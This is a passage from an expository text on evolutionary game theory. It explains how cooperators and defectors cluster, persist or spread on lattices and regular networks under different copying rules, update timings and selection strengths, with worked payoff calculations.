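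Selfish players do not reach the highest total payoff anyway. Szabó and Szolnoki simulated players who tend to switch strategy when doing so would raise their own payoff against their current neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, these players ended up defecting, apart from occasional mistakes. When players gave their neighbours' payoffs the same weight as their own, the population settled into whichever arrangement had the highest total payoff.

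### Defectors that score nothing and survive

In a well-mixed population, a strategy that scores below average becomes rarer. On a network where players copy their neighbours, defection may persist even where it scores zero, because a player can only copy what a neighbour is doing. Szabó and Fáth call imitation "non-innovative" because it cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is playing. If all of a defector's neighbours defect, it will keep defecting whichever of them it copies. If it dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant place, another defector will fill it.

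A model Bergstrom describes shows how such defectors arise. Farmers live on a road around a lake, and each plays the prisoner's dilemma with the farmers on either side. Each son copies whichever of his father and his father's two neighbours scored highest. In the weak game with T = 1.5, a lone defector among cooperators scores 3, more than anyone nearby, so both neighbouring farms switch to defection in the next generation. The three defectors now score 1.5, 0 and 1.5. The middle farm scores 0 because both neighbours copied its defection, and the three farms together score the same 3 points that it previously scored alone.

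Nothing changes after that. The defectors at the ends see a cooperator scoring only 1, and the one in the middle sees only defectors. The cooperators next to the group see another cooperator scoring 2, so they don't switch either. In this model an arrangement is stable if cooperators come in groups of three or more and defectors in groups of two or more.

The gap between scoring well and surviving can be much wider on a grid. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) simulated the weak game on a 100 by 100 grid with eight neighbours per player. Players copied their highest-scoring neighbour only if that neighbour outscored them. At T = 1.8, a three-by-three block of cooperators in a field of defectors neither grows nor shrinks. The cooperator in the centre scores 8, those in the middle of each side score 5 and those at the corners score 3. The best-placed defectors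 outside the block score 5.4, which is more than any of their cooperating neighbours.

If that block contains the only cooperators on the grid, they average 4.4 points and the other 9,991 players average less than 0.01. Nearly all the defectors score zero. They keep defecting because any neighbour who scores more than they do is also a defector, and the cooperator with 8 points is not among their neighbours.

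Small groups of defectors are more exposed, because every member has cooperating neighbours. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) examines such groups when each player has eight neighbours and copies the highest scorer. The smallest group that cooperators can invade is a two-by-two block, which they do if c is less than a quarter of b. Each defector in the block has five cooperating neighbours and receives 5b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is 15 points, while the best-scoring cooperator next to the block has 13, so the block survives. It does not spread, because the cooperators next to it also have cooperating neighbours one step further out who score 16. A lone defector would score 24, and its neighbours would copy it.

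*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi and Mastrandrea, 2026) finds a similar pattern on a ring where each player has two neighbours on either side and belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Each cooperator contributes 1 to every group it belongs to, and each group multiplies its contributions and shares them equally among its members. If the multiplier is 3, a lone defector scores 12, and the most successful cooperator it could copy scores 8.2. For two adjacent defectors, the scores are 9.6 and 7. The defectors' lead shrinks as their cluster grows, yet clusters of defectors can persist almost unchanged as long as players don't switch at random or conform to the majority.

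Having no cooperating neighbours may only delay a defector's conversion. On the four-neighbour grid with T = 2, a defector on a straight border scores 2 and the cooperator facing it scores 3. If players copy their highest-scoring neighbour, the whole front row of defectors switches. The row behind then borders cooperators and switches in turn, until the border reaches the defectors deep inside the block.

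## How copying successful neighbours produces clusters of cooperators

Cooperators can form clusters even if players never move or change their links. From time to time, each player compares scores with its neighbours and may copy a neighbour's strategy. The two players then have the same strategy, so copying can produce clusters even though players don't recognise their own kind. It can cluster defectors as well as cooperators, and the scores determine which clusters last.

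Most of the results rely on two copying rules. Under copy-the-best, a player looks at all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of the highest scorer, unless its own score is at least as high. Under pairwise copying, a player looks at one randomly chosen neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour's strategy the further its own score is below the neighbour's.

### Nowak and May's lattice

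In 1992 Nowak and May placed cooperators and defectors on a square lattice. In most runs, each player played the weak game with its eight surrounding neighbours. All players then updated simultaneously by copy-the-best. This process is deterministic, so T and the starting arrangement determine the rest of the run. Some starting arrangements were random and others were symmetrical, such as one defector in a field of cooperators. For a wide range of T, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, whereas the cooperators would have died out in a well-mixed population.

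A cooperator's score is a whole number from 0 to 8, and a defector's is a multiple of T. As Szabó and Fáth explain, raising T changes how a given starting arrangement develops only when it reverses the order of two possible scores, which happens at fractions such as 8/7, 7/5 and 8/5.

*Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) describes the patterns on a 100 by 100 lattice. At T = 1.10 most players cooperate, and thin, unchanging lines of defectors run between them. At T = 1.35 the lines join into a network and pulse between one and three players wide. At T = 1.65 clusters of cooperators constantly grow, collide, break up and form again, but the share of cooperators stays close to 30 per cent. At T = 1.70 a few static clusters of cooperators sit among defectors.

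The scores explain the pulsing. In a line of defectors one player wide, each defector has six cooperating neighbours and scores 6T, which is 8.1 when T = 1.35. No cooperator can score more than 8, so the cooperators on both sides switch to defecting and the line becomes three wide. The defectors at its edges now have only three cooperating neighbours and score 4.05. The cooperators facing them score 5, so these defectors switch back. At T = 1.10, a defector in the one-wide line scores only 6.6. The cooperators beside it score 5, but they have cooperating neighbours further back who score 8, so they don't switch.

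These figures leave out the extra game against one's own strategy. Including that game moves the main changes to higher values of T, for example from 5/3 to 2.

### One block of cooperators among defectors

A lone cooperator scores nothing and disappears in one step. Cooperators can survive only in groups, and a three-by-three block is the most useful group to follow. The grid shows the scores in and around it, with the cooperators in bold.

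| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| 3T | **5** | **8** | **5** | 3T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |

The best-placed defectors face the middle of a side and score 3T. They switch if the cooperator facing them, who scores 5, does better, which requires T to be below 5/3. The defectors on either side of them also have that cooperator as a neighbour and switch under the same condition. A defector diagonally outside a corner has only one cooperating neighbour, the corner player with 3 points, and its best defecting neighbours score 2T. It switches only if T is below 3/2. The block therefore has four possible fates:

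- Below 3/2, it grows in every direction and becomes a five-by-five block in the next step.
- From 3/2 to 5/3, it grows along its sides but not at its corners, so the next step has 21 cooperators.
- From 5/3 to 8/3, it neither grows nor shrinks.
- Above 8/3, it disappears in two steps.

When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, each cooperator on the edge of a three-by-three block scores no more than its highest-scoring defector neighbour. Under copy-the-best, all eight still keep cooperating because they also neighbour the central cooperator, who scores more than any defector. A two-by-two block has no central cooperator. Each member scores 3 and the highest-scoring defectors score 2T, so the block grows if T is below 3/2 and vanishes if T is above it.

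A lone defector among cooperators scores 8T and converts all eight neighbours at once. In the resulting three-by-three block of defectors, the corner players score highest, at 5T, because each still has five cooperating neighbours. The block spreads if 5T is more than 8, or T is above 8/5. Below that value, it stays the same or shrinks.

Both strategies can therefore expand when T is between 8/5 and 5/3. Cooperators advance along straight borders, where they score 5 and defectors score 3T, while defectors advance at corners. This produces the constantly changing pattern that Nowak describes at T = 1.65, where most starting arrangements lead to the same 30 per cent of cooperators. In the wider range from 3/2 to 5/3, a particular group of ten cooperators, which Nowak calls a walker, can travel across a field of defectors. When two walkers collide, they can set off rapid growth.

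### Which clusters form from a random start

To find out how often such blocks arise, Segovia-Martin counted them on his eight-neighbour lattice of 10,000 players and on a random regular network with the same numbers of players and links. Each player had an even chance of starting as a cooperator, and all players updated together by copy-the-best for 100 steps. He ran this 1,000 times on each network for each of 24 values of T, and a program sorted the remaining clusters by shape. The table shows the average final fraction of cooperators for some of these values.

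| T | Lattice | Random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.15 | 0.882 | 0.635 |
| 1.30 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

On the lattice, cooperation stays high until T is about 1.55, falls to 0.43 at T = 1.60 and has almost disappeared by T = 1.67. On the random network, cooperation begins to fall when T is just above 1.10.

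Defection spreads more easily on the random network because new defectors there have more cooperating neighbours. On both networks, a lone defector converts its eight neighbours. On the lattice, many of those neighbours are next to one another, so even the best-placed new defectors have only five cooperating neighbours. On the random network, a player's neighbours are rarely linked to each other, so each new defector still has seven. It scores 7T, which exceeds 8 once T is above 8/7, or about 1.14. Defection can therefore spread through a field of cooperators when T is above about 1.14 on the random network, but only when T is above 1.60 on the lattice. In the simulations, cooperation starts to fall steeply close to these values.

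Segovia-Martin argues that cooperation collapses on the lattice because too few clusters form, even though well-formed ones can still grow. An isolated three-by-three block can grow at T = 1.60 and 1.65, but cooperation has already fallen by half or more at these values. The irregular clusters that do most of the growing at lower T now stall or break up. Stray cooperators add to the problem by raising the scores of defectors near a cluster.

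With half the players cooperating at random, a lattice of 10,000 contains about 20 three-by-three squares in which everyone cooperates, but these squares have other cooperators around them. A defector facing the middle of a side has three cooperating neighbours in the square. About 81 per cent of the time, at least two of its other five neighbours also cooperate, so it scores at least 5T. For T above 8/5, this beats the 8 points of the player in the centre, and players in the square start to defect. Just above T = 5/3, the runs ended with an average of only 0.23 blocks each.

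The last part of the collapse, from 0.21 to 0.0002, also occurs because blocks stop growing at T = 5/3, so even a run in which one forms ends with about nine cooperators instead of thousands. The 0.21 is less certain because runs at T = 1.65 varied widely and still had an average of 65 changing clusters at the end. Many of them had probably not reached the 30 per cent that Nowak reports.

Above 5/3, the only clusters to survive on the lattice were filled rectangles with at least three players on each side. Just above 5/3, 77 per cent of them were three-by-three blocks and 19 per cent were three-by-four. Copying can thus produce strong assortment while leaving hardly any cooperators. In a population of 10,000 whose only cooperators form one three-by-three block, r is about 0.56, compared with roughly zero at the random start.

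On the random network, the surviving clusters were mostly stars. A star consists of one cooperator, the hub, and its eight neighbours, who also cooperate but have no other cooperating neighbours. The hub scores 8 and the eight outer cooperators score 1 each. Defectors next to the star score T, which is more than 1, so they keep defecting. The outer cooperators keep cooperating as long as T is below 8, because the hub then outscores those defectors. At T = 1.80, 76 per cent of the stable clusters were single stars, and 14 per cent were double stars, in which two linked hubs have 14 outer cooperators between them.

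A cooperating hub that still has some defecting neighbours (an incomplete star) may fail to convert them. A hub with m cooperating neighbours scores m, and a defecting neighbour with q cooperating neighbours scores qT. The defector copies the hub only if m is greater than qT. For example, a hub with five cooperating neighbours can't convert a defector with four cooperating neighbours if T is above 1.25.

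Rectangular and star-shaped clusters both contain at least one cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. Segovia-Martin suggests that this may be the general pattern on regular networks when T is high, but has so far tested it only on networks where each node has eight neighbours.

### Whether everyone has to update at once

In all of these runs, every player updates at the same time. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that players in natural social systems seldom act all at once, and that their information may be out of date. A pattern that depends on simultaneous updating may therefore not occur outside simulations.

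To test this, they repeated one of Nowak and May's symmetrical runs, with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators. When all the players updated at once, they got the same pattern as Nowak and May, with both strategies still present after 217 generations. They then let players update one at a time, in random order, so that each one responded to changes its neighbours had already made. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. Any start that included at least one defector also ended with every player defecting.

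The order of updating matters because it affects the shape of the border between cooperators and defectors. When players update together, a block of defectors keeps straight sides, and cooperators can expand along them. Updating one at a time makes the border ragged, and a defector that sticks out into the cooperators' territory has more cooperating neighbours than one on a straight side. According to the online tutorial EvoLudo, clusters of cooperators can likewise expand along straight edges but are vulnerable at corners and along rugged edges.

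Huberman and Glance also tried basing each player's updates on its neighbours' earlier scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation there was in the end, possibly because new defectors don't immediately profit from their position. So updating players one at a time doesn't always end in universal defection, even in their own simulations.

*More Spatial Games*, a 1994 follow-up to Nowak and May's papers, addressed the objection by comparing fixed with random copying rules and discrete with continuous time. According to Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, Huberman and Glance thought the persistence of cooperators was an artefact of simultaneous, deterministic updating, but later work found that cooperators also persisted with random updates at separate times.

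On a 51 by 51 lattice, Hauert combined both ways of timing the updates with three copying rules, two neighbourhood sizes, and starts of 20 and 80 per cent cooperators. Updating players one at a time slightly reduced cooperation but didn't change the overall pattern. Randomness in the copying rule had a much larger effect. When players chose whom to copy in proportion to scores, so that they sometimes copied someone who had done worse, cooperators with four neighbours hardly survived in the prisoner's dilemma. His runs lasted only 48 generations, which he says tends to overstate the frequency of the rarer strategy.

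The two results can both be right. Patterns like the one Huberman and Glance reproduced arise in the narrow range of payoffs where cooperators win along straight borders and defectors win at corners, so a more ragged border is enough to give defectors the advantage. Hauert surveyed a much wider range of payoffs, most of them far from such a threshold. Szabó and Fáth find that, on the eight-neighbour lattice, cooperators die out at a lower T when players update one at a time with a little noise than when they all update together. But at low T, one-at-a-time updating with noise also eliminates the isolated defectors that persist under simultaneous updating. Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the intricate patterns and the upper limit on T, but cooperators can survive without simultaneous updating.

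Hauert also found that growth of a three-by-three block is a good rule of thumb for whether cooperation persists. With eight neighbours, and payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the block grows along its sides when

T < S + 5/3.

The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become T = 2 and S = −0.5 on this scale. The lattice doesn't save cooperators in this most familiar version of the game, because T would have to be below 1.17. Hauert found that blocks that stand still survive either kind of timing, but that the slightest randomness in copying destroys them, so the few rectangles left in Segovia-Martin's runs above 5/3 would probably not last in a noisier population.

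### Copying one neighbour at a time, with mistakes

Hauert and Szabó used a rule with randomness built in. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares its score with that of one randomly chosen neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / [1 + exp((own score − neighbour's score)/K)].

K measures the noise. Hauert and Szabó set it to 0.1, so a player who is 0.1 points behind a neighbour copies that neighbour with probability 0.73, and one who is 0.1 points ahead still copies with probability 0.27. When the neighbour leads by a full point, copying is almost certain. As K becomes very large, the probability of copying approaches 0.5.

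In the donation game, a cooperator gives another player a benefit b at a cost c to itself. If payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 + c/(b − c) and cooperating with a defector earns −c/(b − c). On square lattices of up to a million players with four neighbours each, cooperators survived only when c/(b − c) was below 0.0211, which means b must be more than 48 times c.

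Copy-the-best favours cooperators far more than noisy pairwise copying does on the same lattice. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours and scores 2b − 4c, while the defectors next to the block score b. The block therefore grows if b is more than 4c. Under noisy pairwise copying, the required benefit is about twelve times as large.

One reason is that a cooperator no longer benefits from having a successful cooperator nearby unless it picks that neighbour for comparison. Suppose c/(b − c) is 0.02, and a cooperator and a defector on an uneven stretch of border each have two cooperating neighbours. The cooperator scores 1.96 and the defector 2.04. The cooperator switches with probability 0.69 if it picks the defector, while the defector switches with probability 0.31 if it picks the cooperator. Under copy-the-best, the same cooperator would keep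 cooperating if one of its cooperating neighbours had three cooperating neighbours of its own, because that neighbour would score 2.98.

Under this rule, clusters also move instead of forming motionless blocks. Hauert and Szabó describe them drifting at random, splitting, merging and sometimes vanishing, and slowly taking back ground from defectors as they drift. Just below the threshold, small clusters of cooperators are scattered through a population that mostly defects. A common approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours can't represent these clusters properly, and it puts the threshold at 0.290, nearly fourteen times too high.

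Cooperators did significantly better on random regular networks than on square lattices, with intermediate results on networks where only some links were rewired. Segovia-Martin found the opposite for most values of T. The result is also surprising because breaking up local neighbourhoods would seem to make it harder for cooperators to cluster.

The two studies differ in the game, the copying rule, the timing of updates and the number of neighbours, so comparing them doesn't isolate a single cause. The number of neighbours seems particularly important, because it determines whether the lattice has triangles of mutually linked players for rewiring to remove. Rewiring removes nearly all the triangles from the eight-neighbour lattice, but the four-neighbour lattice has none. When a lone defector on the four-neighbour lattice converts its neighbours, each of them has three cooperating neighbours,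 as on a random network. This lattice therefore lacks the advantage that slows the initial spread of defection on the eight-neighbour lattice.

In simulations that Szabó and Fáth review, with pairwise copying and almost no noise, cooperators survive on networks where overlapping triangles extend through the whole population, such as the eight-neighbour lattice. Cooperators die out on the four-neighbour lattice and on random regular networks without triangles, however small the temptation to defect. Szabó and Fáth conclude that for this copying rule, the triangles seem to matter more than whether the network is spatial.

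This explains why the lattice has no advantage in Hauert and Szabó's simulations, but not why the random network does better. Chance may be part of the reason. On a lattice, events affect the surrounding area, so a run of bad luck can eliminate cooperators from a whole region. Random links spread the effects more widely. Consistent with this, the number of cooperators on random networks falls linearly as the cost rises, while on the lattice it falls more and more steeply near the threshold. Hauert and Szabó connect this steepening with correlations between nearby players.

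Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators on the four-neighbour lattice survive at the highest temptations (T) when noise (K) is moderate. In the weak game with K = 0.4, cooperators last until T reaches about 1.07. At T = 1.03, they survive only when K is between 0.08 and 1.15.

### What the random start contributes

In most runs from a random start, cooperators do badly early on. Many begin with several defectors around them, and those defectors score well because they have plenty of cooperators to exploit. *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* (Shigaki, Wang and colleagues, 2013) divides a typical run into two periods. In the enduring period, the number of cooperators drops quickly until only compact clusters remain. If any clusters survive, an expanding period follows, in which defectors at their edges switch to cooperating and cooperation recovers.

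Starting with more cooperators can leave fewer at the end. Shigaki and colleagues simulated 10,000 players who updated simultaneously using the copy-the-best rule. On the four-neighbour lattice, the final level of cooperation was highest when about 15 per cent of players started as cooperators, and lower when 85 per cent did. When fewer than 15 per cent cooperated at the start, most runs ended with everyone defecting, though in a few both strategies survived.

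The rarity of two-by-two blocks of cooperators helps explain why starting with too few cooperators is risky. If a random 15 per cent of players cooperate, a lattice of 10,000 players contains about five such blocks. At 5 per cent, only about one lattice in sixteen contains any. Other compact shapes may also survive, but they become rare just as quickly. Szabó and Fáth similarly report that results vary much more from run to run when there are few cooperators at the start.

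When 15 per cent of players start as cooperators, the few clusters that survive have room to grow, and they become larger and more compact until they cover nearly the whole lattice. When 85 per cent start as cooperators, many clusters survive the early losses, but they block each other as they expand, and defectors remain in the gaps between them.

Defectors in small gaps are hard to remove because they have many cooperating neighbours. In the weak game with four neighbours and T = 1.2, a lone defector converts the four cooperators around it. Each of these new defectors has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3.6, while the cooperators next to them score at most 3. Those cooperators don't switch either, because they have neighbours further out who score 4. The group of five defectors therefore persists. Many scattered defectors at the start can leave many such groups.

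How much the starting share of cooperators affects the final share depends on T and on the network. On the eight-neighbour lattice, Szabó and Fáth found that the final share varied with the starting share at T = 1.35, where the pattern soon freezes or repeats, but hardly varied at T = 1.65, where clusters keep forming and breaking up. On random regular networks, Shigaki and colleagues found that a higher starting share usually led to more cooperation at the end.

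## Why a higher average score does not always make cooperators spread

Cooperators who outscore defectors will spread in a well-mixed population, but on a network they may not, though Miller and Knowles treat it as easy to see that they will. *More Spatial Games* reports that in space, the strategy with the higher average payoff can decline steadily to extinction, and that two strategies can coexist without their average payoffs ever becoming equal. The outcome depends on what the paper calls "local relative payoffs".

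In a simple example, cooperators fill one half of a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, and defectors fill the other. Everyone has four neighbours and plays the weak game with T = 3.2, so cooperators average 3.96 and defectors 0.13. From time to time, a player looks at one random neighbour and copies it if it scored more. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it scores at most 3, while the defector beside it has at least one cooperating neighbour and scores at least 3.2. Cooperators therefore copy defectors but defectors never copy cooperators. The cooperators eventually disappear, even though their average score is higher until almost the end.

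The top-scoring cooperators are never neighbours of the defectors who score zero, so the two groups never compare scores. The same is true of the three-by-three block of cooperators at T = 1.8.

### How much clustering random copying produces

The T = 3.2 example is extreme, so it doesn't show how large the gap between outscoring and spreading usually is. Theorists can calculate the gap when scores only slightly affect who copies whom.

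The standard rule for how strategies spread is death-birth copying. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place with a copy of themselves. In cultural terms, a player gives up its strategy and adopts a neighbour's, with some preference for neighbours who scored well. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) sets each player's fitness at 1 − w plus w times its score, and makes a neighbour's chance of winning the place proportional to its fitness. Selection is weak when w is close to zero. If w is 0.01, a neighbour with 6 points beats one with 5 points only 50.2 per cent of the time. Weak selection suits cases where the game is one of many influences on a player's success.

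Ohtsuki and colleagues used the pair approximation to find out how clustered the players become. This method tracks the fraction of cooperators, x, and how often linked players have the same strategy. It ignores larger patterns by assuming that the strategies of a player's neighbours are independent of each other once that player's strategy is known.

Copying produces clusters even if scores have no effect. As before, u is the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and v is the chance that a defector's neighbour does.

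- When a cooperator replaces a defector, the parent is a cooperator, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability v. The network gains 1 + (k − 1)v links between cooperators on average.
- When a defector replaces a cooperator, the parent is a defector, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability u. The network loses (k − 1)u links between cooperators on average.

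Without selection, the two kinds of replacement are equally common. The clustering therefore settles where gains equal losses, at 1 + (k − 1)v = (k − 1)u, which gives

r = u − v = 1/(k − 1).

The assortment r is 1/3 with four neighbours and 1/7 with eight, whatever the fraction x of cooperators. Under weak selection, r reaches this value long before x changes much, so we can treat r as fixed when working out whether selection raises or lowers x.

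### Average scores and the scores of competitors

In the donation game, a cooperator needs enough extra cooperating neighbours to make up for its cost of kc. The number of extra cooperating neighbours it has depends on which defector it competes with.

Across the whole population, cooperators have on average kr = k/(k − 1) more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. Their average score is therefore higher if b/c exceeds k − 1.

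Under death-birth copying, the competitors are neighbours of the same vacant place. The player who died gave both the same benefit, so any difference in the benefits they receive comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. The cooperator has (k − 1)r = 1 more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector does. Its payoff is therefore higher by b − kc, which is an advantage if b/c exceeds k.

If a cooperator competes with a defector right beside it, the cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. But the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average. The defector therefore scores higher by the full cost of cooperating, kc, no matter how large b is.

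The table shows the cooperator's lead when k = 4 and c = 1.

| Comparison | Cooperator's extra cooperating neighbours | Cooperator leads if | Lead at b = 3.5 | Lead at b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperators with all defectors | 1.33 | b/c > 3 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Two neighbours of a vacant place | 1 | b/c > 4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Two adjacent players | 0 | never | −4 | −4 |

With b = 3.5 and half the players cooperating, cooperators average 5.33 points and defectors 4.67, but a cooperator scores less than a defector when the two compete for a vacant place. The cooperator has 3 points and the defector 3.5, not counting what both received from the player who died. If the two are adjacent, the cooperator has 3 points and the defector 7.

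With b = 5, cooperators average 9.33 points and defectors 6.67. The cooperator competing for a vacant place has 6 points and the defector has 5, so death-birth copying now favours cooperators. A defector adjacent to a cooperator still outscores it, by 10 points to 6.

Under death-birth copying, the expected change in x over one generation (as many deaths as there are players) is

w(b − kc) · x(1 − x) · (k − 2)/(k − 1).

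This has the same form as the replicator equation for a well-mixed population, where the cooperators' disadvantage was −c. In a population of 10,000 with w = 0.01 and half the players cooperating, selection removes about 8 cooperators per generation when b = 3.5 and adds about 17 when b = 5. Chance typically changes the number by about 58 per generation, so it may be hard to tell from a single run which strategy selection favours.

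For this reason, theorists usually calculate the probability that one strategy eventually takes over. If the game has no effect, a single cooperator placed at random in a population of N players takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if it raises this probability above 1/N. In a population of 500 with w = 0.001, where half the players start as cooperators, cooperators take over about 47 per cent of the time when b = 3.5 and 56 per cent when b = 5.

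The condition b/c > k is the main result of Ohtsuki and colleagues. They checked it in simulations of 100 and 500 players, with a million runs for each estimate. The benefit always had to exceed k times the cost, and by a wider margin in the smaller population. They suggested that people with few neighbours should cooperate more than people with many, and experimenters later tested this prediction.

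In the weak game, too, cooperators can outscore defectors without spreading. When each player has four neighbours and half the players cooperate, cooperators have the higher average score if T is below 2, but death-birth copying increases their number only if T is below 5/3. At T = 1.8, cooperators average 2.67 points and defectors 2.4, but selection still favours defectors.

### Exact thresholds for finite networks

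The pair approximation assumes an infinite network with no loops. Real and simulated networks are finite and usually have loops, so the threshold of k needed a better justification.

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, provided one for regular networks that look the same from any pair of players. Under death-birth copying and weak selection, cooperation is favoured if

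b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

In a large population, the threshold for b/c is close to k, the number of neighbours each player has. Two linked rings of 18 players each, where everyone has three neighbours, have a threshold of 3.4. If the rings have five players each, it rises to 6. With four neighbours, b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is favoured only in populations of more than 32. If N is 2k or less, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Yu-Ting Chen later proved that the formula for this threshold applies to any regular network when the starting cooperators are placed at random, as Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) recount in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*.

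Triangles of mutually linked players therefore do not affect this threshold, although the pair approximation leaves them out. But they can change r, so the lower threshold of k − 1 for average scores is only approximate on a lattice.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues extended the exact result to networks of any shape in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016). Their condition is that a cooperator must earn more on average than a random player two steps away, because two neighbours of a vacant place are two steps apart. To check this condition, they calculated how long players at different distances hold different strategies before one takes over, assuming that scores have no effect.

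*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives these times for regular networks. In a network of 100 players with four neighbours each, the times are 99 units for players one random step apart, 98 for two steps and 122 for three. The two-step time is low because a quarter of two-step walks return to the starting player, and a player never differs from itself.

A cooperator loses c for 98 units longer than a rival two steps away does. It also receives b from its neighbours for 23 units longer (122 − 99), because its own neighbours are one step away from it and the rival's neighbours are three steps away. Selection therefore favours cooperation if 23b exceeds 98c, or b/c is above 4.26, which is the same threshold that Taylor and colleagues' formula gives.

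Compared with a rival one step away, the cooperator loses c for 99 units longer and receives b for one unit less.

### When cooperators help their own rivals

On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, all of this can be worked out exactly. If a long row of cooperators sits next to a long row of defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator inside its row scores 4, the last cooperator before the border scores 1, the first defector after it scores 3, and a defector further in scores 0.

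Under death-birth copying, the border moves when one of the two players beside it dies. If the first defector dies, the last cooperator (1 point) competes with a defector further in (0 points). If the last cooperator dies, a cooperator further in (4 points) competes with the first defector (3 points). In both cases the cooperator scores one point more, and in general the difference is b − 2c.

With b = 1.5, the same four players score 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 0. In long rows, cooperators average nearly 1 point and defectors nearly 0. But cooperators score half a point less than defectors in both contests (1 against 1.5, and −0.5 against 0), so their numbers tend to fall.

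Under birth-death copying, the order is reversed. A player is first chosen to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Only the two players at the border between cooperators and defectors can move it. With b = 3, the cooperator there scores 1 and the defector scores 3, because each receives b from one cooperator but only the cooperator bears the costs of helping. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that birth-death copying favours defectors on every regular network, however large the benefit.

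Under another rule, called imitation, a player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness. Defectors at the border have high scores, so they tend to keep defecting, and the threshold rises to k + 2. With four neighbours the threshold is 6, so a benefit of 5 is too small.

Pairwise copying also compares adjacent players. According to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), cooperators spread under weak selection only if they outscore, on average, the defectors they are linked to, which never happens on a regular network. Cooperators survived pairwise copying in Hauert and Szabó's simulations because selection was strong. Under strong selection, scores affect which clusters form, and a four-point lead makes a player only slightly more likely to be copied than a one-point lead does.

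Taylor and colleagues explain the difference between the rules by tracing who loses when a cooperator helps a neighbour. If the help gives the neighbour more offspring, those offspring must displace somebody, since the population cannot grow. Under birth-death copying, they displace the neighbour's neighbours, including the cooperator who gave the help. Under death-birth copying, the players who lose out are one step further from the neighbour, and on average they are no more closely related to the cooperator than the neighbour is.

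Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, give a general account of how local competition affects the value of helping. When one player benefits, others lose out, and they group these others into "circles of compensation" around the player who benefits. If players die one at a time and the losses fall on the first circle, local competition exactly offsets the advantage of helping relatives, so a cooperator gains no more from helping a neighbour than from helping a stranger. If the losses fall on the second circle, helping neighbours can be worthwhile.

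They add that the order of birth and death can't matter biologically in itself. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* backs this up with a case where a high score makes a player live longer instead of having more offspring. Birth-death copying can then support cooperation, because the players who compete to survive are usually not neighbours. The outcome depends on how far a player's partners are also its competitors.

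The same paper isolates the effect of helping a rival by removing clusters. In a well-mixed population where each player's current rival is always one of its k partners, cooperators decline at a rate of c + b/k instead of c. With k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, they decline more than twice as fast as in the ordinary model. A network therefore places cooperators beside other cooperators, which helps them, but it may also make them help the players they compete with.

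Cooperation does better when a player's help is likely to come back to it. On a large regular network, a neighbour picked at random would pick the player in return with probability 1/k, and the threshold is one divided by that probability. The same reasoning applies when some links are stronger than others. If each player has four neighbours but interacts with one of them ten times as much as with each of the others, the threshold drops from 4 to 1.64, according to the formula of Allen and colleagues. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) expresses such effects as an "effective degree", the number of neighbours a player effectively has.

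Help can also return to cooperators when players care how their neighbours are doing. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, add λ times the average payoff of a player's neighbours to the player's own payoff. A player therefore gains from its neighbours' success when λ is positive and suffers from it when λ is negative. In their calculations for 50 players, moderate positive weights made cooperation easier and weak negative weights made it harder. On a very large regular network without triangles, the threshold under their model works out at (k + λ)/(1 + λ) for any λ above −1. With four neighbours, it is 3 when λ is 0.5 and 7 when λ is −0.5.

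### What weak selection leaves out

These thresholds are exact only when scores barely matter, but they remain reasonably accurate when scores matter more. Allen, Lippner and colleagues found that their formula remained highly accurate in simulations of irregular networks of 100 players where cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent, the reduction biologists had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

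Stronger selection can change the kind of outcome as well as the threshold. Wang and colleagues show death-birth copying on a 100 by 100 lattice in the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.7. Under weak selection, the pattern looks like random drift, and one strategy soon takes over. When selection is ten times as strong, cooperators and defectors persist together in a changing pattern. A formula for the probability that a strategy takes over doesn't predict how many cooperators such a mixture will contain.

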